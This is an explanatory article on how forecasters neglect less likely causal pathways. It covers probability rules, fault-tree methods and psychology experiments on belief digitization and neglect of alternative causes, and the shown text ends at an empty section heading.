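# Neglect of less likely causal pathways in forecasting

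## What leaving out a pathway does to a forecast

Forecasters who neglect less likely causal pathways estimate the chance of an outcome from the most probable way it could happen, and give too little weight, or none, to the others. Most outcomes worth forecasting can happen in several ways. A bridge can collapse because of corrosion, an overload or a collision with a ship, and the chance of a collapse includes all of these, along with any causes nobody thought of. Psychologists have studied the neglect of less likely pathways and related errors for decades, and safety engineers have developed methods for listing the pathways to an accident and combining their probabilities. People also now disagree about whether forecasters of catastrophe from advanced AI miss pathways or overcount them.

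A causal pathway is a sequence of causes that could lead to a forecast outcome. Suppose a commuter wonders on Monday night whether she will be late for work on Tuesday. A signal fault could delay her train so that she misses her connection, she could sleep through her alarm, or she could forget her pass and have to turn back at the station. Each of these is a pathway to being late. A forecaster's leading hypothesis is the explanation or scenario she thinks most likely. If the commuter's is the train delay, then the alarm and the forgotten pass are secondary pathways, meaning pathways to the outcome other than the one she ranks first. A secondary pathway can be almost as likely as the leading one, and many unlikely ones together can easily be more likely than it.

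If she thinks only about the train, the size and direction of her error depend on how the pathways relate to one another. Two situations look the same to her but affect her forecast quite differently.

### When only one explanation can be true

Sometimes a forecaster doesn't know what has already happened. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) gives the example of a smoky house. Perhaps Mark burned the cookies, in which case dessert will be bad, or perhaps he dropped a cigarette in the bed, which would be more serious. What to expect next depends on which explanation is true. If these are the only possible explanations and they can't both be true, their probabilities must add up to 100%.

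The rule for forecasting in this situation is the law of total probability. Write A and B for the rival explanations, Z for the outcome, and P(Z|A) for the probability of Z if A is true. Then

$$P(Z) = P(Z|A)\,P(A) + P(Z|B)\,P(B)$$

To find the probability of an outcome, a forecaster works out how likely it would be under each explanation, multiplies each result by the probability of that explanation, and adds the products. This works for any number of explanations, provided the list is complete and no two of them can be true together.

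Johnson and colleagues work the rule through with a furry object in the distance. There is a 70% chance that it is a rabbit and a 30% chance that it is a skunk. Of rabbits, 80% hop; of skunks, 2% do. The probability that the object will hop is therefore

$$(0.8)(0.7) + (0.02)(0.3) = 0.56 + 0.006 = 0.566$$

or about 57%. Someone who decides that it is a rabbit, and thinks no more about skunks, replaces the 0.7 with 1 and the 0.3 with 0, and arrives at 80%. That is 23 points too high.

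Almost all of that error comes from treating the rabbit as certain when it was only probable. The skunk contributed just 0.006 to the forecast, so leaving it out and changing nothing else would have given 56%. Psychologists use the term "belief digitization" for treating the leading hypothesis as certain, and the others as impossible, when drawing further predictions from it.

With a different question about the same animal, the error changes sign. Suppose the forecaster wants to know whether the object will smell, and suppose the figures are simply reversed, so that 2% of rabbits smell and 80% of skunks do. The right answer is now 0.014 + 0.24, or about 25%. The person who is sure of the rabbit answers 2%. A little algebra gives the general case:

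$$P(Z|A) - P(Z) = [1 - P(A)] \times [P(Z|A) - P(Z|\text{not } A)]$$

The left side is the error of someone who forecasts from A alone. It equals the doubt that should remain about A times the difference A makes to the outcome's probability. For hopping, that is 0.3 × 0.78, or 0.234. The forecast is too high if the leading hypothesis makes the outcome more likely than its rivals do, too low if it makes the outcome less likely, and unaffected if it makes no difference. The error can't be larger than the doubt, so with 70% on the rabbit, a forecast about the animal can't be off by more than 30 points.

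The size of an error in percentage points is a poor measure of what is at stake, though. Johnson and colleagues imagine someone who wakes from a nap to smoke and puts the chance that the house is burning down at 20%. If that person assumes the smoke is coming from cookies and goes back to sleep, the forecast is off by only 20 points, but the mistake could be fatal.

### When any one of several causes is enough

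The commuter's problem has another shape. Nothing has happened yet, and on a given morning all three mishaps may strike, or one, or none. Their probabilities need not add up to 100% or to any other figure. Say that the train delay has a chance of 10%, the missed alarm 6% and the forgotten pass 5%, and that the three are independent, so that news of one would not change the chance of another. She arrives on time only if she escapes every one of them, which gives

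$$P(\text{late}) = 1 - (0.90)(0.94)(0.95) = 1 - 0.8037 = 0.1963$$

The true chance that she is late is 19.6%, but a late train, the most likely cause, gives 10%. By considering only the train, she has missed about half of the risk, since the train runs on time on nearly half of the mornings when she is late.

The shortfall grows with the number of small pathways, even when each seems negligible. Suppose ten independent mishaps, each with a 2% chance, replace the alarm and the pass. Each is a fifth as likely as the train delay, but the chance that at least one happens is about 18%, and the chance of being late rises to about 26%.

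Engineers meet this structure constantly. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1981, is a manual for drawing fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could bring it about. Where any one of several events is enough, the analyst joins them with an "OR-gate". No current reaches the far end of a wire if the first switch is open, or the second switch is open, or no current arrived at the near end. For two events the rule for an OR-gate, known as the union rule, is

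$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

The last term can never be larger than P(B), so the total can never be smaller than P(A). Leaving out a sufficient cause therefore can't make the forecast too high, because it omits cases in which the outcome occurs and adds none. The forecast will be too low unless the missing cause operates only when the counted one does too, in which case the forecast is right by luck.

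Leaving out a pathway makes the forecast too low for the outcome that pathway leads to. If the same commuter is asked whether she will be on time, she answers 90% when she should answer 80%, so neglecting the ways to fail looks like overconfidence in success. She may also have forgotten some ways of still arriving on time, such as getting a lift from a neighbour, and that omission pushes her forecast of lateness up. The direction of the error is fixed for each missing pathway, but not for the forecast as a whole unless the forecaster has judged the pathways to the opposite outcome about right.

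### Why the chances do not simply add

Adding 10%, 6% and 5% gives 21%, slightly more than the true 19.6%, because mornings with more than one mishap are counted more than once. With the train and the alarm alone, she has only a train delay on 9.4% of mornings, only a missed alarm on 5.4%, and both on 0.6%, which makes 15.4%. Adding 10% and 6% counts the 0.6% twice. The general remedy is to divide the possibilities into cases that cannot occur together, then add their probabilities. The *Fault Tree Handbook* does this for a system of three components that fails when any two of them fail. Its four cases are the three in which one pair fails while the third component works, and the one in which all three fail.

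The correction hardly matters when probabilities are small, so engineers often skip it and call the plain sum the rare-event approximation. The *Fault Tree Handbook* treats this sum as very accurate for independent events below about 10%. If the list of pathways is complete, the sum is also never too low, which is useful in safety engineering. When probabilities are large, the sum can be far too high. Five independent pathways of 30% each sum to 150%, while the chance that at least one of them occurs is 83%.

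Dependence between the mishaps matters more than this double counting. The commuter can't calculate her total from the three percentages alone, because she also needs to know how likely the mishaps are to occur together.

| How the three mishaps relate | Chance of being late | Missed by counting only the train |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen on the same morning | 21% | 11 points |
| All three are independent | 19.6% | 9.6 points |
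| She forgets her pass only on mornings when she has overslept, and the train is independent of both | 15.4% | 5.4 points |
| She oversleeps or forgets her pass only on mornings when the train is late as well | 10% | 0 points |

The first and last rows give the limits, since no pattern of dependence can take the total above 21% or below 10%. Showing that a forecaster ignored two pathways therefore doesn't show how much probability the forecast missed. If the neglected pathways mostly occur when the leading one does, they add little to the total. In the extreme case, a single pathway is listed under two names. A commuter who lists "late train" and "missed connection" separately is counting one pathway twice if the second only ever follows from the first. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls for consistent event names because an event that appears under an OR-gate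 with two names goes into the total twice.

Dependence has the opposite effect when several things must all go wrong together. In a NASA example, any one of three redundant components can keep a system running, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. But if 1% of failures come from a common cause that disables all three, such as an undetected manufacturing flaw, the chance of losing them that way is one in a hundred thousand, which is ten thousand times greater. The common cause has its own branch in the fault tree, separate from the branch for three independent failures. An analyst who assumes independence has therefore in effect left out a pathway, in this case by far the most likely one. Assuming independence when causes are positively related makes a forecast too high if any one cause is sufficient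 and too low if all are necessary, and most serious risk models contain both arrangements.

### What an omission would look like from outside

This arithmetic doesn't show that people actually neglect secondary pathways, but one way to test whether they do is to compare forecasts with events. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, the events to which she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, those at 60% about 60%, and so on. If the commuter says 10% every night for 200 working days, she expects to be late about 20 times and will be late about 39 times. With rival explanations, the errors go in both directions. The person who is sure of the rabbit says 80% for something that happens 57% of the time and 2% for something that happens 25% of the time.

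Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known results, which don't exist for rare or unprecedented events. Psychologists have therefore relied on a test of consistency. They look for subadditivity, which means judging a whole event less probable than the sum of the probabilities given to its parts. The parts must not overlap, because the probabilities of overlapping parts, like the commuter's, should sum to more than the probability of the whole. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler made subadditivity central to an account of probability judgment in which the same person can give one event different probabilities depending on how it is described. But we can't tell from the inconsistency alone which judgment is wrong. The judgment of the whole may be too low because people overlooked some of the parts, or the judgments of the parts may be too high because naming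 something makes it seem more likely than it is.

Researchers have arrived at four views of how people treat causal pathways when they forecast. The first is that people forecast from the most likely explanation alone, which would make their forecasts sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The second is that people who are considering one cause forget others that could produce the same effect, so their forecasts are too low. The third is that people discount any pathway that isn't named, even when a list ends with an "all other causes" entry that covers it. The fourth, which is hard to reconcile with the others, is that people overestimate the pathways that are listed, and a longer list can make a forecast too high.

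## The view that people forecast from the most likely explanation alone

This idea is older than the term "belief digitization". In the early 1970s, psychologists were studying multistage inference, in which the conclusion of one step becomes the starting point of the next. An intelligence analyst who receives a report of troop movements, for example, must first judge whether the report is true, and then what the movements would mean for the chance of an attack. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, described how people might rely on a "best guess", settling on the likelier possibility in the first step and reasoning only from that in the second.

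Edgar Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, tried a problem of this kind on 22 soldiers who had recently trained as image interpreters for the US Army. In one version, an urn holds 95 red balls and 5 blue ones, and a second urn holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws balls from it, and shows them to an agent, who reports their colours but sometimes lies. The soldiers knew how often each agent lied and gave odds on which urn the balls had come from.

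The soldiers took the agent's reliability into account. Their odds fell as it fell, and 20 of the 21 soldiers in the analysis said that they had multiplied by it. This method can give badly wrong odds. Suppose an agent who tells the truth 60% of the time reports one red ball. If the report were certain, the odds on the mostly red urn would be 19 to 1. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 11.4 to 1, but the right answer is about 1.4 to 1. The multiplication allows for doubt about the report but ignores that, if the agent lied, the ball was blue and probably came from the other urn. People can therefore lower their confidence in the leading hypothesis and still neglect what the alternative implies. The soldiers were generally too cautious with reliable agents and too confident with the least reliable one.

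Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found a starker kind of neglect in 1994, in an experiment that Johnson and colleagues later took as their model. Participants looked at coloured shapes drawn by several children. A child called Bob had drawn three of the five triangles. When participants heard about a new triangle, nearly all of them thought that Bob had probably drawn it, with about 60% confidence. They then predicted its colour from Bob's colours alone, when they should have weighted each child's colours by the chance that the child had drawn the triangle.

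Categories might be a special case, though. An animal is either a rabbit or a skunk, so people may be unusually reluctant to keep two categories in mind. Johnson and colleagues wanted to know whether people are also reluctant to keep two causal explanations in mind.

### Changing only what the less likely explanation implies

Johnson and colleagues held the leading hypothesis and everything that followed from it fixed, and changed only what followed from the less likely explanation. People's forecasts should then change unless they treat the less likely explanation as impossible. Comparing forecasts with the right answers would not show what people had neglected, because a forecast can be wrong for many reasons.

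In the main example, Crescent Lake has lost its sculpin fish and crayfish. An invasion of juga snails would explain both losses. So would a simultaneous invasion of scuta snails, which drive out sculpin, and aspera snails, which drive out crayfish. Most people prefer one cause to two, so the juga snails become the leading hypothesis. Participants read how often bacteria multiply in lakes with each kind of invasion, then estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that bacteria have multiplied in Crescent Lake.

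There were three versions of the problem. In the baseline, bacteria "occasionally" multiply under either explanation. In the second version, they "usually" multiply with juga snails and "occasionally" with the other pair. In the third, they "occasionally" multiply with juga snails and "usually" with the other pair. Each participant answered one problem of each type, each with a different story. Forecasts should be higher in the second version than in the baseline whether or not people digitize. The third version tests whether they do, since it differs from the baseline only in what the less likely explanation implies.

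In Experiment 1, participants chose the explanation they found more satisfying and then made the forecast. The forecasts averaged 51% in the baseline, 72% when the more likely explanation implied a high chance of bacteria, and 49% when the less likely one did. Giving the less likely explanation so little weight could still be sound if participants were almost sure of the juga snail explanation. Having to choose one explanation may also have encouraged them to stick with it. In Experiment 2, participants therefore gave a probability for each explanation and made the forecast on a separate page. They gave the juga snails an average probability of 66% and the pair 34%. Yet their forecasts averaged 60.2% when the pair implied a low chance of bacteria and 59.3% when it implied a high one.

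A little algebra shows how far the forecasts should have moved. Let *d* be the difference between "usually" and "occasionally" when both are expressed as probabilities. Changing the word for the leading hypothesis A should raise the forecast by P(A) × *d*, and changing it for the alternative B should raise the forecast by P(B) × *d*. Therefore

$$\text{shift due to B} = \text{shift due to A} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

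In his doctoral thesis, *Cognition as Sense-Making* (2017), Samuel Johnson used this rule to judge how far participants fell short. In Experiment 2, the leading hypothesis moved forecasts by 10.4 points. The alternative should therefore have moved them by 10.4 × 34/66, or about 5.4 points, but they fell by 0.9 points instead.

Experiment 3 removed the need to weigh explanations. In Experiment 3A, participants read that the lake had a 65% chance of having one kind of snail and a 35% chance of having another, and again their forecasts did not rise when the less likely snail implied a high chance of bacteria. Experiment 3B was identical except that it added "about 20% of the time" to "occasionally" and "about 80% of the time" to "usually". With every probability stated, participants came close to using both hypotheses correctly. Their forecasts rose from 34.3% to 48.0%, about 85% of the rise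 that the rule requires.

Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, extended the work to eight studies. They made one hypothesis more plausible than the other by making it simpler in some studies, and by varying its fit with the evidence or its stated probability in others. Participants acknowledged that the weaker hypothesis might be true but ignored it when making predictions. Some of these results had already appeared in the 2015 paper, so the two papers are not separate confirmations.

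In one example from the thesis, the explanations differ in how they fit the evidence. A lake has lost its sculpin, and nobody knows whether it has also lost its crayfish. Juga snails drive out only sculpin, while scuta snails drive out both. People tend to favour the juga snails, apparently because scuta snails would also have driven out the crayfish, which nobody has confirmed. This preference is weaker than the one for a single cause, since only 46% of participants preferred the juga snails in all three of their problems. Even so, those participants' forecasts barely changed, averaging 53.4% in the baseline and 53.0% when the scuta snails implied a high chance of bacteria.

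### Forecasts of asset prices

Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, applied the same design to financial markets, since people might reason more carefully about money than about snails. In one problem, a foreign government is deciding whether to raise or cut public spending. Its leader is worried about the distribution of wealth and is considering an increase. Participants read whether the US stock market was "likely" or "unlikely" to go up under each policy. They then estimated the probability of each policy and the probability that the market would rise.

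On average, participants gave the likelier policy an 83% chance. When the market was likely to rise under that policy, their estimate of the chance of a rise went from 28.8% to 73.0%. When it was likely to rise under the other policy instead, their estimate was 30.3%, although their own probabilities implied 37.6%. A second group gave similar answers when forecasting the share prices of individual companies.

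The table compares these forecasts with those about the lake. For the lake, the final column applies the rule above to the group averages.

| Problem | Both hypotheses imply a low chance | Only the leading one implies a high chance | Only the less likely one implies a high chance | What the forecast in the previous column should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, participants judge the explanations (Experiment 2) | 60.2% | 70.6% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
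| Lake, 65% and 35% stated, the rest in words (Experiment 3A) | 66.0% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 68.9% |
| Lake, everything in numbers (Experiment 3B) | 34.3% | 64.8% | 48.0% | 50.4% |
| US stock market | 28.8% | 73.0% | 30.3% | 37.6% |
| Shares in one company | 30.1% | 75.6% | 32.3% | 40.3% |

Participants may have been surer of the more likely policy than they admitted, so Johnson and Hill ran a version in which analysts gave a 70% chance of higher spending and a 30% chance of lower spending. Participants predicted the level of a stock index in three months' time. They expected a rise of 0.33% in the baseline and 3.57% when the more likely policy was good for the market. When only the less likely policy was good for the market, they expected a rise of 0.37%, almost the same as in the baseline, although the right figure was 1.75%.

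The question in this version is ambiguous, because someone asked for one future price may reasonably name the most likely price instead of the average over all the possibilities. Johnson and Hill reply that nearly everyone would have to read the question that way for the effect to be so completely absent. They also point out that in guessing games where one button pays out 70% of the time, people still choose the other button on roughly 30% of turns, so they don't always choose the most likely answer. The first reply is stronger, since predicting a price is quite unlike choosing a button. The ambiguity doesn't arise in the earlier versions, where participants gave the probability of a rise.

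Across the experiments, the weight that people gave to the less likely event had almost no correlation with their self-reported investing experience or knowledge (0.02 and −0.02). But the participants were members of the public, recruited online. In other samples from the same website, about half owned financial assets and about half had taken a finance course. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about professional investors. Each person's weighting also came from the difference between only two answers, and such a noisy measure could hide a modest benefit of experience. Researchers would need to run the same design on experienced forecasters making real forecasts to find out whether expertise helps.

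If investors digitize, they should overreact to news that changes which hypothesis is most likely. With the furry animal that may be a rabbit or a skunk, if the chance of a rabbit falls from 51% to 49%, the right forecast of hopping drops only from 42% to 40%, but the forecast of someone who digitizes drops from 80% to 2%. Johnson and Hill suggest that jumps like this could partly explain why stock prices swing more than companies' prospects seem to justify. They also accept that laboratory experiments can't settle this, because investors who understand the error can profit by trading against it, which may correct prices.

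### Problems with the evidence

The vague wording is a serious weakness of the lake experiments. If "occasionally" meant 20%, the baseline forecast should have been 20% whichever snails were in the lake. Participants gave 60% in Experiment 2 and 66% in Experiment 3A, so they either took "occasionally" to mean something quite likely or paid it little attention. In Experiment 2, replacing it with "usually" changed what people expected by only about 9 points on average, so the less likely explanation could have changed the forecast only slightly.

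Small effects are hard to distinguish from no effect. The forecasts in Experiment 2 should have risen by about 5.4 points. The measured change was −0.9, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, so the correct rise is only just outside that range. Johnson and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of about 10 favours no change over some change, but the alternative it tests consists mostly of changes several times larger than 5 points. When they compared each participant's answers with what that person's own probabilities required, the Bayes factor for a shortfall was 1.4, which is hardly any evidence.

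Experiment 3A is weaker evidence still, because even the leading cause moved forecasts by only 5.5 points, and the Bayes factor slightly favoured its having no effect. If participants barely responded to the leading cause, their failure to respond to the less likely one is not very informative. Forecasts fell by about 5 points when the less likely cause implied a higher chance of bacteria, which neither sound reasoning nor belief digitization would explain.

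This complicates the comparison with Experiment 3B. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people know less likely possibilities matter but don't use them spontaneously. But adding the numbers also made "usually" and "occasionally" mean very different things to participants, and the effect of the leading cause grew from about 5 points to 30. Some of the improvement may have come from that clearer contrast, which would make any use of the second hypothesis easier to detect.

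This objection mostly doesn't apply to the experiments on asset prices. "Likely" and "unlikely" are also vague, but changing one to the other for the more likely event moved the stock market forecast by 44 points. Changing the wording for the less likely event should then have moved the forecast by about 9 points, but it moved it by 1.5. No single experiment combines clear wording, stated probabilities for both events and a question about probability while still leaving people to work from words alone. But the gaps differ between experiments, and belief digitization would explain most of the results together. The results are good evidence that people often give the second hypothesis much too little weight in short written problems, but weaker evidence that they give it no weight at all.

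The researchers also excluded many people. Johnson and Hill dropped 82 of the 200 participants in their first experiment, 49 of them because they had not rated the expected event as likelier in every problem. This was reasonable because the prediction only applies to people who have a leading hypothesis, but the averages therefore leave out many of those who were least sure which hypothesis was better. Johnson and Hill found similar results when they included everyone in their second experiment, and Johnson and colleagues found the same when they included everyone who had passed their attention checks. Inattention may still have been a problem. In Experiment 3B, 41 of the 113 participants who remained after the first exclusions did not rate the supposedly likelier cause higher in all three problems, even though the text gave the figures.

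An average can also hide differences in how people reason. Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, asked 225 people about two early-warning tests for cancer that disagree about a patient. One test had been right in six of its last seven reports of the relevant kind, and the other in four of seven. Participants had to decide whether the disagreement should change their estimates of the tests' accuracy. In Dewitt and colleagues' model, the better test has about a 61% chance of being right this time. That is lower than its record, so the estimate of its accuracy should fall slightly, and so should the estimate for the other test.

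Only six people lowered both estimates. A third of people raised their estimate for the better test and lowered the other, which would be correct if they knew the better test was right. Most of this group said they had assumed it was, although they put its chance of being right at 76% on average. Another third changed neither estimate. Dewitt and colleagues think both groups treat the choice as all-or-nothing, either acting on the leading hypothesis as if it were certain or waiting until they are sure. Many of those who changed nothing said any change would be wrong until the patient's condition was known. But others in that group thought that a test's accuracy could not change, or that one more case hardly mattered, and about 40% of the group kept or even raised their estimate for the better test after learning it had been wrong. The problem is also much harder than the one about snails.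 Even so, another research team had found that a substantial minority of people reason from an uncertain assumption as if it were a fact.

### When people use more than one hypothesis

Experiment 3B shows that stated numbers help, but the probabilities of the hypotheses alone may not be enough. In Experiment 3A and in the stock index problem, participants knew these probabilities and still ignored the less likely hypothesis. They began to use it when they also had numbers for what would follow from each hypothesis. The soldiers had figures for both the agents' reliability and the contents of the urns, but they still ignored what a lie would imply. Their task required several steps of calculation, so having all the numbers may help only when it is fairly obvious how to combine them.

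Threat may also matter. Jialin Zhu and Murphy found in 2013 that people were more likely to consider several categories when the categories were dangerous or threatening than when they were emotionally neutral. This would make sense if people check a second possibility when ignoring it could hurt them. Johnson and Hill saw this as a reason to expect better reasoning about investments, but did not find it. However, their participants had no money at stake, and a fall in the stock market is a milder threat than a dangerous animal. It is still unknown whether people consider less likely explanations more when they forecast disasters than when they forecast bacteria in a lake.

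### Why people might reason this way

Johnson and Hill describe belief digitization as a sensible way to save effort when an inference has many steps. With two possibilities at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences to consider, far more than anyone can follow in their head. If someone can follow only one branch at each step, the most likely one is the best choice. But the risk of error grows with the number of steps. If the more likely possibility has a 70% chance at every step, the whole sequence has less than a 3% chance of being right. The error from ignoring the other sequences can't exceed their combined probability, but that is about 97% here, so the limit offers almost no protection.

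Johnson and Hill also connect their results with conviction narrative theory, David Tuckett's account of how people make decisions when the future is very uncertain. In this theory, people build a story that explains the past, extend it into the future, and let their feelings about where it leads guide their choices. A story is a single sequence of events, so someone who forecasts this way follows one causal pathway and has no obvious way to include another. The results fit this account, but Johnson and Hill didn't test it directly, because they did not vary how much participants thought in stories.

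Jonathan Evans's more general singularity principle holds that people consider one possibility at a time when they think about hypothetical situations. To use both explanations for the lake, a participant has to imagine it with juga snails and judge the chance of bacteria, imagine it again with the other pair, and then combine the two answers. In 2020, Johnson and colleagues argued that people digitize because it spares them this work, since they have a limited capacity to simulate outcomes in hypothetical worlds. That would explain why knowing that bacteria multiply "about 80% of the time" helped participants, because they no longer had to imagine anything. But full numbers may also make people treat the task as a maths problem, as Johnson and colleagues had suggested in 2015, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations. If Evans is right, people could make the error even when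 they are certain about what has already happened. For example, someone who knows that one cause is present could still forget that other causes might produce the same effect.

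## The view that people who are given one cause forget the others

When a doctor knows that a patient is depressed and estimates how likely the patient is to be lethargic, psychologists call the judgement predictive, because it goes from cause to effect. If the doctor knows only that the patient is lethargic and estimates how likely depression is, the judgement is diagnostic, because it goes from effect to cause. Other causes of lethargy, such as poor sleep, matter in both cases. They make lethargy more likely in a depressed patient, since they may produce it even if the depression doesn't, but they make depression less likely in a lethargic patient, since they could explain the lethargy instead.

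If the doctor forgets these other causes, her forecast will be too low, even though she is right to be certain about the depression.

The usual rule for the right answer is the noisy-OR. It works like the OR-gate in a fault tree, except that a cause can be present and still fail to produce the effect. Let *s* be the strength of the named cause, meaning the probability that it produces the effect by itself when it is present. Let *a* be the combined strength of all the other causes, meaning the probability of the effect when the named cause is absent. If the causes work independently, the effect fails to occur only when all of them fail, so

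$$P(\text{effect}\,|\,\text{named cause}) = 1 - (1 - s)(1 - a)$$

Fernbach and Rehder (2013), in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, taught students about an invented type of star called a Myastar. Suppose that high density gives a Myastar many planets 40% of the time, and that 75% of Myastars without high density have many planets for other reasons. The chance that a dense one has many planets is

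$$1 - (0.60)(0.25) = 0.85$$

Someone who drops the second factor answers 40%, which is 45 points too low. The shortfall is always *a*(1 − *s*), so it is largest when the named cause is weak and the others are strong. If high density worked 80% of the time, the right answer would be 95%, and someone who forgot the other causes would be only 15 points too low.

Forgetting the other causes has a more obvious effect on diagnosis. Suppose half of all Myastars are dense, and density again works 40% of the time. Then 42.5% of Myastars are dense and have many planets, while another 37.5% have many planets but are not dense. A Myastar with many planets therefore has a 53% chance of being dense, but someone who forgot every other cause would be certain it was dense.

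### Ruling out the other causes

Researchers can test whether people consider other causes by ruling those causes out and seeing whether their answers change. If people do consider them, they should then judge the effect less likely when predicting it from the given cause, because it has fewer ways to occur, and judge the cause more likely when diagnosing it from the effect. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2010) reports three studies that used this test.

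The first study involved 265 mental health practitioners on a course in psychopharmacology, 70% of them medical doctors. Half predicted a symptom from a disorder, such as lethargy in a woman with depression, and the other half reasoned from the symptom to the disorder. They answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and answered again the next day knowing that no other cause was present. In the second study, 75 students at Brown University judged everyday goals and the actions that might achieve them. In the third, 63 students judged whether a property would pass from one thing to another. In both student studies, different people answered the two versions of each question, on a scale from 0 to 100.

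| Participants | Prediction, other causes possible | Prediction, other causes ruled out | Diagnosis, other causes possible | Diagnosis, other causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health practitioners (1 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Students, goals and actions (0 to 100) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| Students, passing on a property (0 to 100) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

Predictions hardly changed in any of the studies, while diagnoses rose in all three. The difference could partly arise because the diagnostic question becomes easy when only one cause remains. If the symptom is present, that cause must be responsible, whereas a prediction still requires a judgement somewhere in the middle of the scale. Fernbach and colleagues reply that the students' diagnoses also depended on how strong the other causes were, but their predictions did not.

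The practitioners' results matter because most of the evidence for belief digitization came from members of the public. Clinical training didn't lead the practitioners to consider other causes when they made a prediction. Their diagnoses were also inaccurate. When every other cause was ruled out, they raised their rating for depression, but only to 6.7 out of 10, when it should have been close to certain.

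### Whether the predictions are too low

The table doesn't show which predictions were wrong. If people give the same answer whether or not other causes are present, their answer might be too low when those causes are present or too high when they are absent. To find out, researchers need to know how strong the same people think each cause is.

In *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, Fernbach and Darlow (2009) collected those beliefs from 180 people. One set of questions concerned a drug-addicted mother and her newborn baby. Some participants judged how likely her addiction was to cause addiction in the baby, and others judged how likely a baby was to be addicted if its mother was not. Another group predicted how likely the baby of an addicted mother was to be addicted. Across 40 such problems, predictions averaged 72%, but applying the noisy-OR to the participants' own beliefs gave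 81%. Diagnoses averaged 70%, as those beliefs implied they should.

This suggests that people's predictions are too low by about 9 points on average, at least for problems like these. It is weaker evidence that people ignore the other causes completely. Each pair of problems had one version with strong alternative causes and one with weak ones. Predictions should have been 8 points higher in the strong versions, and they were 5.7 points higher. Fernbach and Darlow could not distinguish that difference from chance, but it is also fairly close to the correct 8 points. Their better evidence for complete neglect is that people's predictions matched the strength of the named cause alone more closely than they matched the full formula.

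*Causal Conditional Reasoning and Conditional Likelihood* (Fernbach and Darlow, 2010) reports the same pattern with different problems, along with how long people took to answer. People took slightly longer to diagnose than to predict, at 6.2 seconds against 5.9. They took longer still to diagnose when an effect had many possible causes, but the number of causes made no difference to how quickly they predicted. This is what we would expect if people search for other causes only when they diagnose, though the differences were a fraction of a second.

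Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people overestimate predictions compared with diagnoses, because reasoning from cause to effect comes more naturally. Their participants thought a blue-eyed mother was more likely to have a blue-eyed daughter than a blue-eyed daughter was to have a blue-eyed mother. The two chances should be equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Fernbach and colleagues reply that this result comes from a single question. In *Asymmetries in Predictive and Diagnostic Reasoning* (2011), they tested a wider range of scenarios and again found that predictions were too low, while diagnoses roughly agreed with people's other beliefs.

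They explain the difference by what each task requires. To make a prediction, people imagine how the cause they have in mind would produce the effect, and they can do this without considering other causes. To make a diagnosis, they have to compare that cause with others that might be responsible. Neglecting other causes can make a prediction too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on the outcome. A doctor who considers only an elderly patient's heart failure will overestimate the chance that he survives five years, because other illnesses could also kill him. A graduate student who judges her job prospects from her current research alone will be too pessimistic, because she leaves out the research she has yet to do.

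### When a weak reason lowers a forecast

If people forget other causes once they have one in mind, giving them a weak reason to expect something could make them expect it less. In *When Good Evidence Goes Bad* (2011), Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported five experiments in which this happened and named it the weak evidence effect. In one question, described in Brown University's announcement of the work (2011), participants estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read about a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who did not. Yet other people, shown only the statement about the tax credit, rated it as evidence for more such cars.

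Under the noisy-OR, a genuine cause can never lower the chance of its effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that other developments will put enough of these cars on the road, and a 5% chance that the tax credit would do it alone. The right forecast with the credit is 52.5%. Someone with no particular cause in mind may think of falling battery prices or stricter emissions rules and arrive at about 50%, while someone who thinks only about the tax credit will arrive at 5%.

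The effect also appeared when money was at stake. In two of the experiments, participants chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if an event happened. The bet pays more on average if the event has more than a one in three chance. Participants who learned that a Republican candidate in a close race had won an endorsement were less willing to bet that the party would win the House of Representatives in 2010. Those who learned that a fridge had lost power for 30 minutes were less willing to bet that the milk inside would spoil.

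But weak evidence might lower a forecast for another reason. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) point out that when someone who wants to persuade us offers a weak argument, we can infer that they had nothing better. They tested this with a game in which a contestant sees five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and must show one to a judge. The contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above five inches. A six-inch stick is weak evidence that it is, but the contestant's choice to show that stick also suggests that none of the others is longer.

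Of the 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants acted as judges and saw weak evidence, their belief in the contestant's claim fell to 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The others' belief stayed at 50. Nobody in this game had forgotten a cause, and those who lowered their estimates were reasoning sensibly.

Someone reading about the tax credit could likewise suspect that a writer with a better argument would have used it. This is less plausible for the fridge, since nobody is trying to persuade anyone that milk will spoil. Barnett and colleagues did not test the questions from 2011, and they accept that both explanations could be partly right. The weak evidence effect is less convincing evidence of neglect than the studies in which participants learned that there were no other causes, because nobody in those studies was trying to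 persuade them.

### Whether people misunderstand the question

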